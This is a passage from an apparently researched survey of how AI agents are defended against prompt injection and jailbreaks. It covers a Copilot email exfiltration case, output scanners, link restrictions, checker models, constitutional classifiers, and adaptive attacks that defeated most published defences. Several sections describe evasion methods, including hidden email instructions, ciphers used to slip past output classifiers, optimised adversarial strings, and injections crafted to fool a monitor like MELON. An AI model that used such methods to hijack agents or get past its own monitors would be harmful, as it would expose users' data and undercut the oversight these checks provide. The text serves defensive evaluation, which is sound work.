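The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Any one of these checks could have stopped the theft if it had covered the method used. The link filter recognised only one link notation, and the list of approved sites didn't account for what those sites could be made to do. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National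 Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from external content, and organisations can reportedly restrict its use of outside messages.

Reddy and Gujral expect that strict limits on where the program can load images from would have prevented the automatic leak, as would having a person review outside content. They doubt that tags around outside text or a scan of outgoing data would have been enough. These are judgements, since they did not reproduce the attack or test the defences.

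Willison (2025) calls the leak an extended version of one that researchers had found in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier case in Copilot, where an email caused the assistant to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Security developed an attack that needed no click.

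### Searching for secrets and personal data

The simplest output check searches the agent's text for data it should not disclose, which works because many secrets have a recognisable format. International bank account numbers, for example, contain two check digits, calculated so that a rearranged version of the number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. A scanner can use this to tell a real account number from a product code of the same length, because only about one random string in 97 passes the test. Access keys for online services are even easier to find because they often begin with a fixed prefix.

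Passwords have no fixed format, but they often look random. A scanner can measure this with the entropy of a string,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of its characters that are $c$. Ordinary English letters have an entropy of about 4.2 bits per character, while a long random string in base64 approaches 6. Reddy and Gujral suggest flagging bursts of high-entropy text because they may be encoded data. Unfortunately, the links in many newsletters contain long random codes for counting clicks, so they would raise false alarms. A random string in hexadecimal, which has only 16 different characters, has an entropy of at most 4 bits and would look no more random than English.

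An agent can easily evade pattern matching by changing the form of the data. An account number no longer fits the pattern if it is encoded in base64, spelled out in words or split between two messages. Paraphrase is harder to catch, because a sentence saying that a supplier has raised its prices by a fifth can reveal a trade secret without containing any string that a filter would search for. A scanner also finds the same bank details whether the assistant is sending an invoice to a thief or to the user's accountant, so the program needs a separate rule about which recipients are allowed.

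Patterns work better when the output is code, which has a fixed grammar. LlamaFirewall includes CodeShield, a scanner that checks code written by an agent for known security mistakes. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested it on 50 hand-labelled samples in each of several programming languages. CodeShield found 79% of the insecure code, and 96% of its warnings were correct. At Meta, a first scan of about 60 milliseconds resolves around 90% of cases, and a slower scan handles the rest.

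### Restricting links and images

A developer can stop leaks through links by not displaying any links. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business this way. But this also removes links that users may want, such as the link to a price list in a newsletter they asked the assistant to summarize. Displaying only links to approved sites keeps some links working and still prevents leaks, as long as none of those sites forwards requests to other sites. A program that posts messages in Slack can also turn off link previews for those messages.

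OpenAI's solution, Safe Url, checks the whole address instead of only the site. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI* reports that the system checks whether a link already exists on the open web. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain data from the user's inbox, but one the agent has just assembled might. If the system can't verify the link, the agent pauses and lets the user decide. OpenAI says Safe Url looks for cases where information from the conversation would reach a third party, and either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. It covers searches as well as page visits in Deep Research.

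An agent's choice between harmless public pages can still reveal information to whoever owns them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* therefore suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session, or caching the page so that later requests never reach the site. Either measure would reduce the leak but not stop it. The blog also warns that the URL check protects only features whose developers remember to use it. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) welcomes, goes further by limiting outgoing network requests in general.

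### Asking a second model about each action

These checks don't test whether an action fits what the user asked for. If a user asks only for a summary and the agent forwards an invoice, the checks can miss the problem because the invoice contains no suspicious link and is supposed to include bank details. A second model can check for this by comparing each proposed action with the user's request.

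After each step, AlignmentCheck, the third part of LlamaFirewall, gives a large language model the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action. The model describes what the agent is doing and reasons about whether this could serve the request. If it concludes that the agent is pursuing some other goal, the program stops the agent. The model is instructed to give the agent the benefit of the doubt and to count an action as misaligned only if it is clearly unrelated to the request and has some effect.

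In a test log that Chennabasappa and colleagues reproduce, the user asks an agent to send two people feedback about their websites. The checking model approves a visit to the first site, then flags the agent when it opens another site that the user never mentioned. The two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, a noticeable delay for an agent that makes dozens of calls.

Chennabasappa and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on the same stored AgentDojo logs they had used for Prompt Guard 2, with Llama 4 Maverick as the checker. AlignmentCheck cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, compared with 7.5% for Prompt Guard 2 alone. Using both guards lowered it to 1.75%, so they complement each other. If their errors were independent, the rate would have been about 1.2%, so they also miss some of the same attacks.

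AlignmentCheck also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, interrupting almost one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. Smaller checking models blocked attacks too but interrupted far more ordinary tasks. On Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, half of them malicious, Llama 4 Maverick detected over 83% of hijackings with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

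The AgentDojo results are limited in the same way as the Prompt Guard 2 results, because the logs contain only one attack wording. The scoring probably also overstates how well the check works, because it counted an attack as stopped if the checker raised an alarm anywhere in the log, even after the harmful action. On the other hand, a live agent might recover from some false alarms if the program told it to try a different step.

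Redirections like those in Dingeto and Leeney's AgentRedBench are harder to catch. If the newsletter gives a false address for the accountant, sending the invoice there still fits the user's request, so a checker that doesn't know the right address has no basis for blocking it.

An attacker can also try to manipulate the checker, since it is a language model reading text that the attacker may have influenced. AlignmentCheck reduces this risk by leaving tool results out of what the checker reads, and Meta recommends scanning the rest with Prompt Guard. Some hostile text can still reach the checker if the agent repeats it in its reasoning or in a tool call. Leaving out the tool results can also make the checker's judgment worse, because it can't see that the accountant's new address came from a stranger's newsletter.

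Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend AlignmentCheck mainly for agents that handle sensitive data or take critical actions. They are considering running it only for risky actions, which a developer could also ask the user to approve.

### Constitutional classifiers

Output filters can also be classifiers that score a reply for forbidden content. One example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a pair of filters for a model's input and output. They guard against jailbreaks by users seeking dangerous knowledge, chiefly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are not designed to stop agents from being hijacked, and their rules do not forbid actions such as forwarding an invoice. Their results still matter here because they have faced more hours of attack by people paid to break them than any other filter pair.

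Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Programs translate and rephrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks for the training set. If a new danger emerges, Anthropic can add it to the constitution and generate fresh examples without waiting for real ones.

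The input classifier reads the user's prompt as a whole. The output classifier has to work faster, because users see a reply while the model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability $p_k$ that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and the program stops the reply as soon as this exceeds a threshold. The training loss for a reply of $T$ tokens is

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{next}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{BCE}(y,p_k)$$

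where $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the right answer. $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, with a weight of $\lambda$, and stabilises the training. As training progresses, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace $p_k$ with the highest estimate so far, because a single high score is enough to stop a reply and the program can't take back that decision.

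On a sample of prompts from human red-teamers, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction came from the input classifier, but the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed.

### What the 2025 tests found

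Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, for which it offered up to $15,000. To qualify, a jailbreak had to work on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending over 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

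The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version that needed less computing power and had new rules about chemical weapons. They tested it mainly with machine-generated attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of these attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming were done on the prototype, although they are often mentioned together with the later version's low refusal rate.

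Willison was disappointed that the contest looked only for universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a gap. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail, and participants broke the easiest question in over 30 reports. Sharma and colleagues respond that a novice building a weapon would need reliable answers at many steps. Their simple model assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, so if the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This supports their criterion for weapons, although a patient attacker could retry the steps that failed. The argument does not apply to the mailbox, because one success is enough to steal an invoice.

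The contest also revealed faults outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found a bug that had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response. Many of the other high-scoring reports exploited the grading. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write an answer so long that it matched many of the points the grader expected.

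In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them found a universal jailbreak, and another came close to one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

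The most successful methods included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. A filter that searches outputs for bank details has the same weakness. Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a novice would struggle to judge, and because Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

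### Reading the question and the answer together

Attackers can exploit the separation between input and output filters. They can scatter a forbidden question through a harmless-looking prompt so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it. They can also ask for the answer in a private code that the output classifier can't interpret without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that both methods worked against the first generation of classifiers but made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such attack and to 32.3% with another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

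Anthropic's successor system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first and then reassesses the exchange as the model writes. AlignmentCheck similarly compares an action with the user's request, since in both cases the output may look harmless by itself.

A large exchange classifier takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, the check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The program then combines the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of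 55%. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The probe faces a difficulty in training that also affects the older output classifier. A harmful reply and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, but the label applies to the whole reply, so ordinary training pushes the estimate for that sentence towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each token by

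$$w_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens. Tokens that the probe considers harmless have low scores and hardly count, so it can rate a harmless opening correctly without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply gets a high weight and a large penalty. The averaging prevents one odd word from stopping a reply.

The table compares four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

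| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

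The final system clearly adds less computing than the earlier one, with Anthropic putting the extra at roughly 1%, down from 23.7% in 2025. It is probably more secure too, but this is less certain because the comparison depends on very few events. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between tests. Still, about 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak of the final system.

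Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025. The drop is about a third compared with the first-generation filters in the table, which refused 0.073%.

Cunningham and colleagues report that skilled attackers with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports successful automated attacks on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and on the input classifier that protects GPT-5.

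## How guardrails fare when attackers adapt

People have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, but most guardrails have only been tested on a fixed list of texts. These texts can include sophisticated attacks, but they don't change in response to the guardrail. When Google tested defences for Gemini 2.0, it optimised its injections against the undefended model, then replayed them unchanged with each defence in place. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* calls this a non-adaptive setting. An attacker who knew that an inbox assistant used a particular filter would start by revising the injections to get past it.

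Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks. Their study appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority.

### The attackers' methods and budgets

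The twelve defences fall into four groups. Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model on attacks. Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor and a classifier from Protect AI are detectors. DataSentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

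A search program attacked eight of the defences on AgentDojo, using 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate injections at a time, and the program ran them against the defended agent. A critic model then scored each result from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure wouldn't have distinguished a near miss from a hopeless attempt. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score. The search could make at most 800 attempts per pair.

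For the other four defences, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that had no safety training. They gave it the methods section of each defence's paper and allowed it 160 attempts per case, in 32 sessions of five. They used a gradient attack only on RPO.

One contest had over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges each used one AgentDojo task pair, and together they covered ten models and five defences. Participants could see the user's request and watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, but they weren't told whether a defence was in place. Shorter injections scored more points, which encouraged people to keep improving an attack that already worked.

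### What the adaptive attacks achieved

The table covers the ten defences against prompt injection. The AgentDojo figures for the detectors are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| StruQ | at most 2%, handwritten attacks | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
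| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, Llama-3.3-70B | 23% | 76%, or 95% knowing the design |
| DataSentinel | almost no misses | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The remaining two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against jailbreaks, and the adaptive attacks succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time.

The two columns count success differently. A fixed attack uses one text per task pair, while the search counts a pair as broken if any of up to 800 attempts works, so some of the increase comes from repetition alone. The 1% for spotlighting is also a best case, because it comes from an agent running Meta-SecAlign, which resisted the fixed attack 95% of the time even without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting only reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%, leaving little protection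 for an adaptive attacker to remove.

People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both had attacked, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares one run of the search with hundreds of people, and Nasr and colleagues think that several runs would have helped the search considerably. Of the three participants who tried all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contest's tables list a 0.0% success rate for three defended agents, which seems to contradict the claim that people broke everything. This is probably because the rates were rounded, or because the contest counted an attack only if the agent also completed the user's task.

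### Why each kind of defence failed

Instructions and markers identify outside content for the model, but they don't specify which steps the user's request requires. An injection posing as a necessary step could therefore get past sandwiching.

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign failed because they were trained on attacks prepared in advance. The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly beat trained defences by imitating instructions from the developer. Nasr and colleagues point to the same pattern in image recognition, where training on fixed or weak attacks failed repeatedly. Only training against attacks optimised during training gave real robustness, and then only to attacks of that type. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red is closer to that method than the training of StruQ or Meta-SecAlign.

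Detectors are neural networks too, so an attacker can search for text that fools both the detector and the agent. The successful texts often read like routine office notes, with no sign of an attempt to override anything. A detector that flagged them would also flag many real notes. Dingeto and Leeney built AgentRedBench around this problem.

DataSentinel and MELON both depend on an injection changing the result of a check. Against DataSentinel, the attacker found texts that redefined the agent's task without affecting the check. MELON reruns the agent with a neutral task and compares the tool calls. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is working on the user's real request, so the second run produces no matching tool call. The search found such texts 76% of the time even before it was given any information about how MELON works.

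### Attacks with access to the weights

An earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave attackers even more access. The attacker had the weights of the agent's model and of any detector, and knew the prompts. The study tested eight defences on agents running Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. These were a warning, delimiters, sandwiching, paraphrasing, adversarial training and three detectors.

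The attacks added an optimised string of tokens to the injection. To beat a detector at the same time, the program minimised a combined loss,

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{detect}}$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the agent is likely to start the attacker's tool call, $L_{\text{detect}}$ is low when the detector is likely to call the text harmless, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The detection rate of Protect AI's classifier fell from 61% to 1% on attacks against Vicuna-7B and to 10% on those against Llama3-8B. For a defence that paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it, the program optimised a second string that made the paraphraser write out the first.

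Attacks using optimised strings succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on 100 test cases from InjecAgent. Without any defence, the original injections had succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna-7B but only 9% on Llama3-8B. The success rate on Llama3-8B rose because the optimised strings were much better attacks than the originals, not because the defences weakened the model.

Attacks that needed two steps succeeded less often. On Llama3-8B, attacks that needed one harmful action succeeded 87% of the time on average, while thefts that required the agent to fetch data and then send it succeeded 57% of the time. Forwarding an invoice the assistant hasn't opened yet would take two steps. Zhan and colleagues optimised their attack strings only for the agent's first action, so a better attack might narrow this gap.

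Both models are small and old, and few attackers have the weights of a commercial model, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The study is more useful for confirming that the same kinds of defence fail under a different method. StruQ has also failed in tests by Jia and others, cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). Adapted gradient attacks scored between 0.80 and 1.00 against it, where 1 means complete success.

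### Were the tests too generous to the attacker?

A stranger who attacks an assistant through a newsletter can't watch it respond or read a detector's confidence score. The stranger usually can't try 800 versions, and each failure on a live target risks detection. Damianakis and Psounis, who gave their own attacker similar advantages, say that results obtained this way don't estimate real-world risk. They defend giving the attacker these advantages as a way to find which weaknesses remain in a model that resists most fixed attack texts.

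Allowing so many attempts is less unrealistic than it looks, however. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, and the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker can also practise in private and send the real target only the finished version. Anyone can sign up for a public email assistant and test newsletters on their own mailbox, and three of the four detectors are free to download.

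*AutoDojo* tests an attacker with less knowledge and a smaller budget. Its program has six rounds to revise its injections for each attacker's goal. It doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask, and learns only how many times each injection worked. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against Protect AI's classifier from 7.2% to 15.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. These rates are far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached against PIGuard, but the models and tasks differ, so the gap isn't due to knowledge and budget alone. Even this limited attacker got 54.2% of its attacks on GPT-4o-mini past PIGuard when the user had left the choice of action to the content the agent read, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything.

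The choice of model also matters. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on all 80 pairs, so any protection had to come from a filter in front of it. The table shows the search's results on three models. The medians exclude pairs that the search never broke.

| Agent's model | Defence | Fixed attack | Search | Median attempts | Ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
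| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| | MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | none | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 64% | 93 | 38% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences made agents no more robust. Most of their results support this, but those for GPT-5 Mini do not. With spotlighting, attacks on that model succeeded on about 22 fewer of the 80 pairs, and the defence did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks. The difference is large, though it may partly be luck, since they say results vary a lot between runs. They expect a bigger attack budget would also give high success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

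Newer models resist adaptive attacks for longer. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. Attack success rates above 90% are therefore out of date as an estimate for an agent with a strong current model. The result also supports Nasr and colleagues' main point, because a test that stopped at 150 queries would have missed more than half of the successful attacks.

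The twelve scores can't be used to rank the defences, and Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing them. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model produced a particular phrase, whereas an attack on Meta-SecAlign had to get an agent to call tools. Even detectors tested on the same 80 pairs are hard to compare. PIGuard's better score came with a large loss in performance on ordinary tasks, so it may have stopped more attacks partly by blocking more inputs of every kind.

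### Is it worth making attacks more expensive?

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack beats it. A developer might reply that locks and alarms can be beaten too, but people still buy them because they make burglary slower and riskier. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks, and they call them a useful but limited part of a defence. They object to calling a defence robust based on a test without a determined attacker.

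Researchers can measure how much harder a guardrail makes an attack by counting the attempts needed. PIGuard increased the median number of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, while spotlighting increased it only to 14. The earlier estimate by Wang and colleagues of over $100 for 10,000 queries works out at about a cent per query, so 33 extra attempts would cost the attacker well under a dollar, plus the cost of the model that writes the injections. The extra attempts hardly matter if the attacker can practise in private. They matter much more if every attempt has to go to the real target, because a user who finds 46 strange newsletters in the inbox may well become suspicious.

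The contest gives one example of a larger effect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. MELON lowered the rate for five of the six models in that comparison. No other defence in the contest did so consistently, and some were associated with higher rates. With spotlighting, for instance, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. There is no obvious reason why markers would help attackers, so the rise probably reflects who attempted which challenge and how much they had practised. This possibility also weakens the evidence for MELON, as does the use of only one task pair in each comparison.

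Making attacks more laborious therefore deters some attackers more than others. A mass mailer won't make the extra effort, but someone who wants one company's invoices can do a few hundred practice runs. A developer who has tested an agent only against fixed attacks knows very little about how it would fare against the more determined attacker.

### Does stacking filters help?

If one filter misses some attacks, a developer can add another. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of malicious newsletters. If their misses are independent, 100 of every 1,000 newsletters get past the first filter and the second stops 90 of those, so 10 reach the assistant. But filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same texts. If each filter has a miss rate of $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

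$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, both filters miss 5.5%, so 55 newsletters get through instead of 10. With a correlation of 1, the second filter catches nothing the first one missed, but it still adds false alarms unless the two filters' false alarms also overlap. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail and these errors are independent, together they wrongly flag almost 2%.

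These figures apply to senders who each write only one newsletter. An attacker who keeps rewording the text needs an average of 10 tries to get past one filter and 100 to get past two whose misses are independent. With the correlated filters, the average is only about 18. Even when the misses are independent, an attacker who can see which filter blocked a text, and can fix that problem without undoing progress on the other, needs only about 20 tries, 10 for each filter. The attacker can then send the successful newsletter to many users of the same assistant, and the filters' average miss rate becomes a poor guide to how many copies get through.

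Combinations of guardrails, such as LlamaFirewall's two guards, have shown some benefit against fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues say their adaptive attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, but they give no success rates for stacks of detectors. Zhan and colleagues tested no combinations but thought they might be stronger. Their combined loss suggests that an attacker with the weights would add one more loss term for each detector.

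The closest available test of stacked defences combines PIGuard with Meta-SecAlign, whose base model is Llama-3.3-70B. The search broke 61% of pairs with PIGuard in front of ordinary Llama and 64% with PIGuard in front of Meta-SecAlign, so Meta-SecAlign's training made no visible difference to the success rate. It did raise the median number of attempts from 45 to 93, compared with 14 for Llama without any defence. The agent with both defences completed only 38% of ordinary tasks.

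Layers should help more if they fail for different reasons. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities a red-teaming program had found, PIGuard 12.5% and spotlighting 7.3%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked. A second text classifier would probably add little to a stack like that. A rule that the forwarding tool only accepts addresses the user has approved is a better second layer, because wording that gets past the classifier doesn't affect the list of addresses.

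### Defences that have held so far

Nasr and colleagues left out defences, such as CaMeL, that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. Most of their attacks were bound to fail against these, because the injected text arrives too late to change which tools the agent will call. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Five of the researchers also helped to design CaMeL, so a test by others carries more weight.

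*AutoDojo* tests ten defences against an adaptive attack. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, let through 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and lowered completion of ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. ROPE also did well, though it shares some researchers with *AutoDojo*. DRIFT, which relies on a language model for some of its checks, was less stable. The adaptive attack more than doubled the success rate against it on every model, though only to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

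Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the security company LaunchSafe, tested Progent separately with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent's model. Progent cut the average success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Since this adaptive attack did worse than the fixed ones, it was probably weak, and the result is little evidence of how Progent would fare against a stronger one. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template on a weak model, and they describe the result as consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to beat than detectors, but not as proof of it.

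*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split for a different task, keeping secrets placed in the model's context. An attacker program revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output filter written in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Filtering output is harder for an agent that handles a mailbox, because the developer can't list every sensitive sentence in advance and the user often wants to see the data.

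A defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against a stronger one. *Agent Swarms* ran an existing public attack program on the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used, and the program broke 2 of them. The study's own attacker broke 6 within 25 queries to the same model. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injections, tested its defence against the PISmith attacker, whose reward was zero in most settings. The paper still claims protection only against static attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

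The choice of tasks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *AttriGuard* (2026) aims to test its own defence against attackers with full knowledge of the system, which most earlier papers did not attempt. But it excludes tasks in which the user explicitly lets outside content decide what the agent does, such as working through an emailed to-do list. The exclusions affected only 4 of 96 user tasks, and there are good reasons to treat delegation separately, but *AutoDojo* found agents easiest to hijack on tasks of this kind. None of the defences that have held up has yet faced a public contest or a search for attacks on the scale that Nasr and colleagues used.

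## What developers report for agents in use

People who let an agent read their mail mostly depend on the protection its developer built in. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on how it tested the model's abilities and risks. Some cards now include attack success rates for prompt injection. The tests differ in who attacked, how many attempts they had, whether the success rate is per attempt or per scenario, and whether safeguards outside the model were on.

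### Anthropic's browser agent

In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model read web pages and click on them. The attacks came from a program that tried and combined injection techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's first preview lowered this to 7.6%, and improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. The improvements were better classifiers for scanning outside content and a better way of steering the model after an alarm. They helped older models about as much, cutting the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%.

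Anthropic now uses a different browser test, with 129 environments kept out of the models' training. Professional red-teamers supply the attacks and get ten attempts per environment. The agent runs in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, and a program checks whether each attack succeeded. Anthropic compares the model alone with the model in auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. In auto mode, probes inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. For a planted newsletter to result in a stolen invoice, its instructions would have to get past the probes, the model would have to follow them, and the classifier would have to allow the forwarding call.

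The table shows results from both browser tests and from two others in the Opus 5 card. In the last two columns, the first figure is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the number of scenarios broken at least once. The figures for Opus 4.8 and later models are with reasoning on. In coding and computer use, "safeguards on" means probes only.

| Model and setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
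|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Program combining known techniques | 100 | 8.0%; not given | 1.4%; not given |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
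| Opus 4.8, coding | Shade | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
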